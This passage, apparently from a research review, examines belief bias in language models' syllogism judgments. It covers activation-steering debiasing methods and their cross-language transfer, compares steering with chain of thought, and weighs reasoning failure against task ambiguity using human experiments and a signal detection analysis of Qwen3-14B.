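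The gain in Llama-3.2-3B is impressive, but the model itself may not be reasoning better, because the second step is a classifier with access to 2,400 correct answers. If the steering is strong enough, the final verdict is the classifier's. The result still suggests that the model's activations contain information about validity that it doesn't fully use in its answers.

### From English to nine other languages

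Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, report how accurate the classifier is, which makes its contribution easier to judge. They trained a linear probe on English syllogisms to predict validity. They also computed an average activation for valid arguments and another for invalid ones, $C_{\text{valid}}$ and $C_{\text{invalid}}$, using only arguments the model had judged correctly. When the probe predicts class $c$, their simplest method changes the activation to

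$$h' = h + \alpha(C_c - h).$$

They set $\alpha$ to 1, which cancels $h$ and leaves $h' = C_c$. The class average replaces the argument's own activation, and only the probe's prediction is kept from that activation, although later layers can still read the argument's words from earlier positions. We would therefore expect the steered model to be about as accurate as the probe.

The next table gives accuracy in percent, with everything built on English data.

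| | English | Probe, English | Nine other languages | Probe, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.1 → 97.3 | 97.3 | 65.3 → 83.4 | 87.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.7 → 89.6 | 97.4 | 67.4 → 82.3 | 91.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.0 → 92.5 | 93.2 | 60.1 → 71.6 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9 → 87.4 | 91.7 | 57.6 → 77.0 | 82.7 |

In English, Qwen and Mistral match their probes almost exactly. When the probe was right, the steered models were right 100% of the time in English and at least 97% of the time in other languages. (The published English accuracies for Gemma and Llama are too low to be consistent with that 100%.) The steering therefore almost always makes the model give the probe's answer, and the probe's accuracy limits how well it transfers.

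The largest reported gain, 36%, is a relative increase. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, averaged over all ten languages, including English, rose from 58.9% to 80.3%, or about 21 points. Accuracy fell in some languages after steering. Mistral's fell from 58.6% to 49.6% in Telugu, and EuroLLM-9B's fell from 62.3% to 56.4% in Italian.

An English probe still works to some extent in Russian or Chinese, so the activations separate valid from invalid arguments in a similar way across languages. But the foreign syllogisms were translations with the same simple structure, so the probe might be responding to translated patterns of "all", "some" and "no" rather than to validity in general.

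### Replacing words with letters

A syllogism written with letters gives a model nothing to believe or disbelieve. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use this to define a target for steering. They paired each of 2,780 English syllogisms with a letter version, so that "All flowers need water" became "All X need Y". Steering then takes four steps:

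1. Run the model on the letter versions and keep the activations from those it judges correctly.
2. At each of five or six layers, mostly in the middle of the network, train a small network called an Abstractor to turn the activation for a worded argument into one for a letter version.
3. Run the model normally on a new worded argument and use its last activation to predict the letter-version activation $\hat h$.
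4. Run the model again and blend the prediction into the activation $h_t$ at each position of the argument.

The blending formula is

$$h'_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,h_t + \alpha_t\,\hat h,$$

where $\alpha_t$ rises steadily from 0 at the start of the argument to a maximum at the end, usually between 0.4 and 0.6.

Training also uses the correct answers. If the model misjudges an argument's letter version, the target becomes the letter version of a different argument with the same validity, from the same logical form if possible. A second part of the training objective pushes the prediction away from letter versions with the opposite validity. The Abstractor therefore learns both to remove content and to separate valid from invalid arguments.

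The researchers multiply accuracy by one minus the bias, measured as the absolute value of the content effect score, so a model with 90% accuracy and a content effect of 0.1 gets 81. The first column below shows ordinary accuracy on the letter versions, and the others show this combined score on English syllogisms that use words instead of letters.

| | Letters, accuracy | Words, unsteered | Steered | Fine-tuned | Chain of thought |
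|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 50.8 | 95.4 | 98.6 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.7 | 72.3 | 97.8 | 95.8 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 84.0 | 51.8 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 69.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94.0 | 79.4 | 97.0 | 97.7 | 86.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.3 | 30.2 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 34.3 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 85.1 | 63.9 | 97.6 | 96.3 | 76.2 |

The combined score can't exceed accuracy, so steering must have brought every model's accuracy above 95%. Unlike the debiasing vector, this method did much more than redistribute errors.

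Even completely removing the influence of content would leave some logical errors. When the arguments used letters (first column), the models showed almost no bias but still got 6% to 17% of the arguments wrong. Mistral-7B accepted every valid argument and about 29% of the invalid ones, while Qwen2.5-7B rejected about 28% of the valid ones.

With steering, accuracy on worded arguments was 4% to 17% higher, in relative terms, than accuracy on arguments written with letters. An Abstractor that only put the model in the state it would have been in after reading letters would be unlikely to exceed the accuracy on letters, so the improvement probably comes from the correct answers used in training. In a separate test, Maraia and colleagues trained one Abstractor for valid arguments and another for invalid ones, then used the true answer to choose between them. Accuracy was about 100% across the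 six widely used languages tested, so the method makes few errors once the right Abstractor is chosen.

Fine-tuning with the same kind of supervision did about as well, with an average combined score of 95.9 against 97.0 for steering. The advantage of steering is that users can switch it off. Steering also transferred from English much as the probe-based method did, raising the average score from 47.8 to 85.6 in the six widely used languages and from 52.0 to 68.4 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

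The letter-based approach doesn't work on every model. The cross-language study also trained networks to predict letter-version activations, and steering Llama-3.1-8B with them gave English accuracies of 51.2% and 61.9%, against 58.9% without steering. Even a simple linear mapping failed. Llama had done poorly on the letter versions, which may have left few good targets. None of the six models in the table is a Llama model.

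### Steering compared with written reasoning

In the table above, steering beats chain of thought in all six models, by 25 points on average. But the prompt told the models to finish within a few sentences, which may have limited how much chain of thought helped. When Bertolazzi and colleagues let Qwen3-14B reason, it reached 98.47% accuracy with a content effect of 0.017, for a combined score of 96.8. That is well above the 83.1 for chain of thought in the table and close to the 97.8 for steering. The comparison is rough because the syllogisms were different, but it suggests that steering's lead depends heavily on how the model was asked to reason.

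Written reasoning can also reintroduce belief bias. In one example, the premises were "All cows are mammals" and "Some mammals are not birds", and the conclusion was "No birds are cows". The model called the argument valid on the grounds that a bird is not a mammal. The conclusion would follow if that fact were a premise, but it isn't one.

Valentino and colleagues compared steering against prompting with four worked examples, but not against chain of thought. The examples were a weak alternative, lowering Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 75.7% to 51.9% and raising its bias score from 14.4 to 65.1.

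Steering with a fixed vector adds almost no computation when the model runs, and the Abstractors need one extra pass, while a chain of thought may take hundreds of tokens. But steering requires access to the model's activations, and usually a set of arguments with known answers. The best reasoning models already show very little belief bias on short syllogisms, so steering is probably less useful for getting the most accurate verdict than for studying the bias or improving models that must answer immediately.

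### Tests on other material

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested their vector only on syllogisms from the set they built it on. The other studies went further, with mixed results.

Valentino and colleagues applied their fixed vectors to two other reasoning tests. ProntoQA requires deductions from several premises, and Rulebreakers tests whether models can detect cases where formal logic and factually acceptable inference conflict. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text worse.

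| | Perplexity, English | ProntoQA accuracy | Rulebreakers accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +2.0% | 49.6 → 53.6 | 40.2 → 38.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +8.6% | 62.2 → 52.2 | 92.0 → 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +4.0% | 53.6 → 56.4 | 88.2 → 88.2 |

They describe this as partial generalization, but the gains on ProntoQA are small, and both models that improved stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing between true and false. Gemma-2-9B lost 10 points even though its bias on syllogisms had almost disappeared, so low bias on one set of arguments doesn't imply better deduction elsewhere.

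The Abstractors raised perplexity by no more than about 5% at the best settings, but they interfered with factual knowledge. On exam questions in several languages, accuracy in subjects such as geography and biology fell sharply as steering became stronger. Accuracy in algebra and formal logic suffered less, but it didn't improve on average. A user would have to switch the Abstractors off for factual questions, which limits their use in conversations that mix facts with logic.

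Rewording the syllogisms did less damage. In the cross-language study, "All celestial bodies are stars" became "Every single celestial body is a star". With the simplest steering method, accuracy on the reworded English arguments was 4 to 9 points lower than on the originals but 16 to 24 points higher than without steering. The abstract also mentions partial transfer to other logical tasks, but the paper gives no results for them.

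None of these studies describes keeping whole logical forms out of the training data. A classifier or Abstractor could therefore learn which familiar patterns of quantifiers are valid, without learning anything that applies to new ones. Researchers could test this by developing the steering method on some forms and measuring accuracy and bias on the rest. Higher accuracy as well as less bias on the unfamiliar forms would be much better evidence that steering had improved the model's logic.

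## Reasoning failure or a reasonable reading of the task?

The steering experiments count a verdict as correct if it matches the argument's logical validity, which assumes the model was judging validity. When a model rejects a valid argument with a false conclusion, it may have failed to set its beliefs aside, or it may have answered a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask.

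### Three questions behind one prompt

If somebody tells you that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland, you could play along, correct the mistake or ignore the remark. Any of these might be the helpful response, which is why Yu and colleagues call their capital-city task ambiguous.

The question "Does this follow?" can also be unclear. Outside logic classes, people rarely argue from premises they think are false, so someone who asks this question often wants to know whether to accept the conclusion. In *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, Macchi, Poli and colleagues (2019) discuss an invalid argument with a true conclusion: all flowers fade, all roses fade, so all roses are flowers. They suggest that the natural reply in conversation would be "We know this, so what?" An experiment that accepts only "valid" or "invalid" doesn't allow that reply, and someone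 who answers "valid" may just be agreeing that roses are flowers.

A reader could reasonably interpret the prompt as any of at least three questions. The table shows the right answer to each.

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the conclusion follow? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Is the argument sound? | Yes, if the premises are true | No | No | No |
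| Is the conclusion true? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A model that judged soundness perfectly would have a content effect score of 0.5 if all the valid arguments with believable conclusions had true premises. A model that judged only the truth of the conclusion would score 1, and neither model would have made a mistake in reasoning.

The case for calling these errors failures is that the question in most logic experiments is about the argument's form. "Valid" is a textbook term that any current assistant can define. If a model recognizes a valid form when the content is neutral but rejects the same form when the conclusion is false, belief has influenced a judgment that should not depend on it. A student who did this in a logic exam would lose marks, even if people use "valid" differently in everyday speech.

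### What the prompts asked for

How well each case holds up depends partly on the wording, which varies a lot between studies.

| | Wording | Guidance about false premises |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" | None |
| Ortu and colleagues | "Redefine:" before the false statement | One word |
| Bertolazzi and colleagues | "Say 'valid' if the conclusion logically follows from the premises, otherwise say 'invalid'" | None, but defines "valid" |
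| Joishy and colleagues | Use only the premises | Ignore factual correctness |

The ambiguity argument is strongest for the first prompt, which contains no instruction. Rewording questions like it can completely reverse a model's answers. The ambiguity argument is weaker for validity judgments. Bertolazzi and colleagues tried three wordings of their answer-only prompt, and for all ten models the average content effect score was within about 0.02 of the score for the first wording. One wording asked about the argument's "logical soundness", which strictly speaking requires true premises. But none of the three told the model to suppose that the premises were true, so the results show only that the bias persists when much the same request is reworded.

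Lampinen and colleagues found that removing the instructions before their questions did not substantially change the overall results. But on their easiest task, about puddles and seas, a simple instruction could greatly reduce Chinchilla's bias, and a few worked examples took its answers from heavily biased to nearly perfect. On syllogisms, the bias persisted even with examples. Clarifying the task therefore seems to help most when the model can already do the logic, which makes misunderstanding a less convincing explanation for errors on harder problems. Still, Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may have led models to infer the wrong task.

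### Changing the instructions given to people

Psychologists have tested the same possibility in people by rewording the question. Macchi and colleagues gave students the argument about roses and asked one group, "Does the conclusion follow from the premises?" They asked a second group whether the conclusion "necessarily" followed, and a third whether they could infer it "following the criteria of Logic". The table gives the percentage of each group that correctly rejected the argument.

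| | No training in logic | Trained in logic |
|---|---|---|
| "Follow" | 4 | 10 |
| "Criteria of Logic" | 41 | 67 |
| "Necessarily follow" | 66 | 77 |

The trained students had taken a university logic course of at least 64 hours and its exam, yet 90% of them answered the plain question incorrectly. Most trained students answered correctly when the question was clearer, so they can hardly have lacked the ability. Macchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent failure of logic comes from a task that doesn't distinguish truth from validity.

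The effect is very large, but it comes from a single invalid argument. The students who got the new questions never judged a valid one, so we can't tell from this experiment whether "necessarily" simply makes people more reluctant to say yes, which would lead them to reject more valid arguments too.

Macchi and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier success in reducing belief bias. In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* (1992), Newstead, Pollard and colleagues gave people long instructions that explained logical necessity and told them to reject any conclusion they were not absolutely sure about. People then rejected 83% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 8% in Evans, Barston and Pollard's first experiment. But they also accepted fewer valid arguments with believable conclusions, 75% compared with 92%.

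In *Debiasing by instruction* (1994), Evans, Newstead and two colleagues tried to reproduce this improvement. With the same instructions, people rejected only 56% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and belief still had a significant effect. In another experiment, elaborate instructions that did not mention logical necessity reduced the effect of belief, which is some evidence against the idea that "necessarily" is the crucial word. They concluded that instructions can reduce belief bias but not eliminate it.

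In 1983, Evans, Barston and Pollard told people to assume that the premises were true, but belief bias persisted. Macchi and colleagues think the instructions may have made the problem worse, because they mentioned truth and logical deduction together. In an experiment on arguments with "if", people drew fewer conclusions from statements they disbelieved, and telling them to assume the premises were true did not weaken the effect. So some of the human bias comes from unclear questions, but clear instructions don't reliably remove the rest.

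### A lower threshold or worse reasoning

Signal detection theory can separate two effects that belief might have. It assumes that each argument seems valid to some degree, called its strength. Valid arguments are stronger on average than invalid ones, but the two groups overlap, so a person judging them sets a threshold and answers "valid" whenever an argument's strength exceeds it. Sensitivity is how far apart the two groups are, and the criterion is where the person puts the threshold.

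In 2010, Chad Dubé, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued that believability changes only people's criterion for calling an argument valid. On this account, people demand less evidence when the conclusion is believable, but they are just as good at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Their account, which treats belief bias as a response bias, contradicts most theories of belief bias, which hold that belief changes how well people reason.

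Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, show why the usual comparison of accuracies can't settle the matter. Let $H$ be the share of valid arguments that a person accepts (the hit rate) and $F$ the share of invalid ones (the false alarm rate). If we rewrite the content effect score in these terms, it becomes

$$\mathrm{CE} = \frac{H_{\text{believable}} + F_{\text{believable}}}{2} - \frac{H_{\text{unbelievable}} + F_{\text{unbelievable}}}{2}.$$

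The content effect score measures how much more often a person says "valid" when the conclusion is believable, giving equal weight to valid and invalid arguments. Rotello and Heit show the problem with this measure using abstract syllogisms that nobody could have beliefs about. One group heard that 85% of the arguments were valid and another heard that 15% were, although both saw the same set. If we treat the first group's answers as the "believable" ones, the score is 0.30. A large score can therefore arise when the content is the same, because people have some other reason to say "valid" more often.

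Klauer and Kellen reanalyzed the data behind the response-bias account and argued that belief bias is more than response bias. Critics have also disputed the account's interpretation of the data, because a believable conclusion might make every argument seem stronger without changing the threshold for accepting one. In the standard model, this produces exactly the same answers as a lower threshold.

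Stephens, Dunn and Hayes tried to separate these two explanations in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias* (2017). They gave one group of students only believable conclusions and another group only unbelievable ones. To make the premises hard to disbelieve, they linked the categories through nonsense words such as "krabbers". They reasoned that if believable arguments merely seemed stronger, each group would adjust its threshold to the arguments it saw, and the difference between the groups would disappear. The difference remained. The first group accepted 82% of valid and 58% of invalid arguments, while the second accepted 75% and 34%. They take this as support for response bias and defend the account further in *Belief bias is response bias* (2019).

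This argument assumes that people adjust their thresholds, which they may not do. The students could not have known that half of the arguments they judged were invalid. Someone with a fixed idea of how convincing a valid argument should feel would accept more of the believable ones in either design.

The largest analysis partly supports Dubé and colleagues. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) combined 22 studies with 993 participants and found that believability does not generally change people's sensitivity, though it may for some people, depending on their reasoning ability, and for some problems. *The SDT Model of Belief Bias* (Trippas, Handley and Verde, 2013) had found an effect on sensitivity for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones.

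### Sensitivity and criterion in Qwen3-14B

Bertolazzi and colleagues don't report these two measures for language models, but we can calculate them from Qwen3-14B's accuracies when it answers without written reasoning. Its hit rate is its accuracy on valid arguments, and its false alarm rate is 100% minus its accuracy on invalid ones.

The usual formulas are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

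The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the valid and invalid groups, and is 0 for a model that can't tell them apart. The criterion, $c$, is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the groups. It is negative when the model leans toward "valid" and positive when it leans toward "invalid".

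For believable conclusions, $z(0.9733) = 1.93$ and $z(0.0917) = -1.33$. Sensitivity is therefore $1.93 + 1.33 = 3.26$, and the criterion is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(1.93 - 1.33) = -0.30$.

| Conclusion | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity, $d'$ | Criterion, $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 97.33% | 9.17% | 3.26 | −0.30 |
| Unbelievable | 60.92% | 2.94% | 2.17 | 0.81 |

When the conclusion is unbelievable, the criterion moves by 1.11, which means the model has a considerably higher threshold for calling an argument valid. Sensitivity also falls by 1.09, which a change of threshold alone would not produce. This drop is the opposite of the traditional claim that people reason better when the conclusion is unbelievable.

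The criterion shift is more certain than the fall in sensitivity. The published percentages fit a test set with 75, 87, 120 and 102 arguments in the four groups. With those counts, the approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.7 to 1.5 for the shift and 0.2 to 2.0 for the fall in sensitivity. When accuracy is this high, a few arguments can change sensitivity a lot. If the model had rejected four of the valid arguments with believable conclusions instead of two, its sensitivity for believable conclusions would have been 2.94 rather than 3.26.

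However, the same pattern appears in other models. Four of the ten accepted every valid argument with a believable conclusion, which makes $z(H)$ infinite. In each of the other six, sensitivity was higher for believable conclusions, though only slightly in Qwen3-32B (2.82 against 2.68). False premises are the likely reason, as they are for the larger log-odds effect on valid arguments. Stephens and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using nonsense words, and testing the models on similar arguments would show whether their sensitivity still falls when conclusions are unbelievable.

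The calculation also assumes equal variance, meaning that the strengths of valid arguments vary as much as those of invalid ones. If they don't, moving the threshold can change $d'$ even when the language model's ability to tell the arguments apart stays the same. The 2018 meta-analysis supports the assumption for people, but it may not hold for a language model. The assumption can mislead even for people. In the between-groups experiment, the same formula gives sensitivities of 0.71 and 1.09 for the two groups of students, but a fuller statistical model that used their confidence ratings showed no difference. Researchers could check the assumption in a language model by using the difference between the logits of "valid" and "invalid" as a confidence rating.

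Neither measure shows whether the model misunderstood the task. A higher threshold for unbelievable conclusions could come from belief interfering with the judgment of form or from ordinary caution about surprising claims. But the high sensitivity rules out the possibility that the model judged only whether conclusions were true. Such a model would accept valid and invalid arguments equally often once believability was held constant, so its sensitivity would be zero.

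### Belief as part of a rational answer

Some theories also give belief a proper place in judging an argument. *Some arguments are probably valid* (Tessler and Goodman) models a reasoner who imagines concrete situations in which the premises hold and considers what else is true in them. *Logic, Probability, and Pragmatics in Syllogistic Reasoning* (Tessler, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2022) treats a syllogism as a conversation. Linglib, a project that has formalized this second model, describes two steps. A listener first uses the premises to update the probabilities of different Venn diagrams, which represent the ways the categories could overlap. A speaker then chooses the conclusion that best conveys the result to someone else.

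These are general models of syllogistic reasoning, but they make it easy to see how belief could enter. The listener has to start with some probabilities, and for real categories these will reflect what the listener knows. Suppose a person is 99% sure that all roses are flowers. Learning that both flowers and roses fade hardly changes this, so

$$P(\text{conclusion} \mid \text{premises}) \approx P(\text{conclusion}) = 0.99.$$

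A person would be right to answer "very likely" when asked how likely the conclusion is given the premises, but "no" when asked whether the premises establish it, because they were just as sure of the conclusion before reading the premises. If letters replaced roses and flowers, the person would have no such prior knowledge and would answer both questions cautiously.

A valid argument with a false premise has a similar ambiguity. Validity guarantees that

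$$P(\text{conclusion}) \ge P(\text{all premises are true}).$$

If a reader thinks there is a 2% chance that the premises are all true, a valid argument guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 2% likely, so the reader can fully understand the logic and still disbelieve the conclusion. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues argue in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* that probabilistic theories don't need the usual contrast between logic and belief.

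This account explains why a rational reader might use belief, but only if the reader takes the question to be about the conclusion's probability. If a model is instructed to judge validity and interprets the instruction correctly, using belief is still an error. The account also fits Qwen3-14B poorly. A model that accepted whatever was probable given the premises should accept most invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but Qwen3-14B accepts only 9% of them.

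### Which errors each view can explain

Based on the inferred group sizes, Qwen3-14B made 50 errors without written reasoning. In 34 of them, it rejected a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, as someone judging soundness would. In another 11, it accepted an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, as someone judging truth would. No single alternative reading of the task explains both results, because someone judging soundness would have rejected those 11 arguments, and someone judging truth would have accepted all 120 invalid arguments with believable conclusions. To attribute the errors to ambiguity, one would have to suppose that the model switches between readings from one argument to the next, which is hard to distinguish from belief sometimes affecting its judgments of validity.

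The soundness reading also does not easily explain why the model accepted the 53 valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, since none of them is sound. With a chain of thought and the same definition of "valid" in the prompt, it accepted about 85 of the 87. That favors the reasoning-failure view, although thinking for longer may also help a model understand the question.

People's errors fit the ambiguity view better. In the first experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard, participants accepted valid and invalid conclusions equally often when the conclusions were believable, as if judging only whether they were true. But validity did affect how often participants accepted unbelievable conclusions, so this reading can't explain all their answers.

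Some errors have nothing to do with belief or truth. Lampinen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla tended strongly to call syllogisms with nonsense words valid, whatever their form. More recent models also make mistakes on syllogisms written with letters. These arguments have no real-world truth to confuse with validity, so the errors come from faulty logic or a general preference for one answer.

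### Tests that would tell the views apart

The most direct test is to tell the model to suppose that the premises are true, even if they are absurd, and compare its answers with its answers to the ordinary question. If the model had misread the task, this instruction should raise its sensitivity for unbelievable conclusions and move its criterion for them closer to the one for believable conclusions. The test has to include both valid and invalid arguments, or it will have the same weakness as the experiment on roses. Joishy and colleagues' result counts against the ambiguity view, because their models showed a clear bias despite being told to ignore factual correctness. But there was no matching condition without the instruction, so we don't know how much it helped.

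Answering counterfactual questions like those of Yamin and colleagues requires knowing which other facts still hold, and the word "suppose" doesn't specify them. A syllogism avoids this problem because its conclusion has to follow from the two premises alone.

Invented words help separate errors of pure logic from errors that depend on familiar content. If a model judges an argument form correctly with "blargs" and "zimons" but not with dogs and cats, it can do the logic, and something about the familiar content interferes. But a reasoning failure and a misreading of the task would both produce this pattern, so invented words can't show which one caused the errors.

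Asking about truth and validity separately halved the gap for Joishy and colleagues. The ambiguity view readily explains this, since a first question about truth shows that the second must be about something else. But a single prompt with both requests should have made the distinction just as clear, and it did not help. So the result also fits a model that understands the distinction but has trouble applying it.

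A fuller test would follow the design of *Logic, Beliefs, and Instruction*, in which people judged the conclusions of logical arguments by either validity or believability. The results went against the theory that belief supplies a default answer that logic sometimes overrides. Bertolazzi and colleagues already use separate prompts for validity and truth, but their truth prompt shows the statement without an argument. A fuller test would give a model the same arguments under both instructions. If its verdicts were the same under both, it would not be distinguishing the two questions. If they differed, but believability still affected its validity judgments and validity still affected its believability judgments, misreading the task would be a less likely explanation.

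Researchers could use probes to test whether a model that answers wrongly has still judged validity correctly internally. The probes used in the cross-language steering experiments predicted validity much better than the models' own answers did, which is some evidence that this happens. This alone doesn't show whether the models failed to reason or were judging soundness instead, because judging soundness also requires working out validity.

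Combining the probe with a change of instruction would be much more decisive. Suppose the model rejects an argument even though the probe can read "valid" from its activations. If the model accepts the argument once the prompt tells it to assume the premises are true, it already had the right information and needed a clearer question. If it still rejects the argument under the clearer instruction, and the probe still reads "valid", ambiguity can't explain the error.
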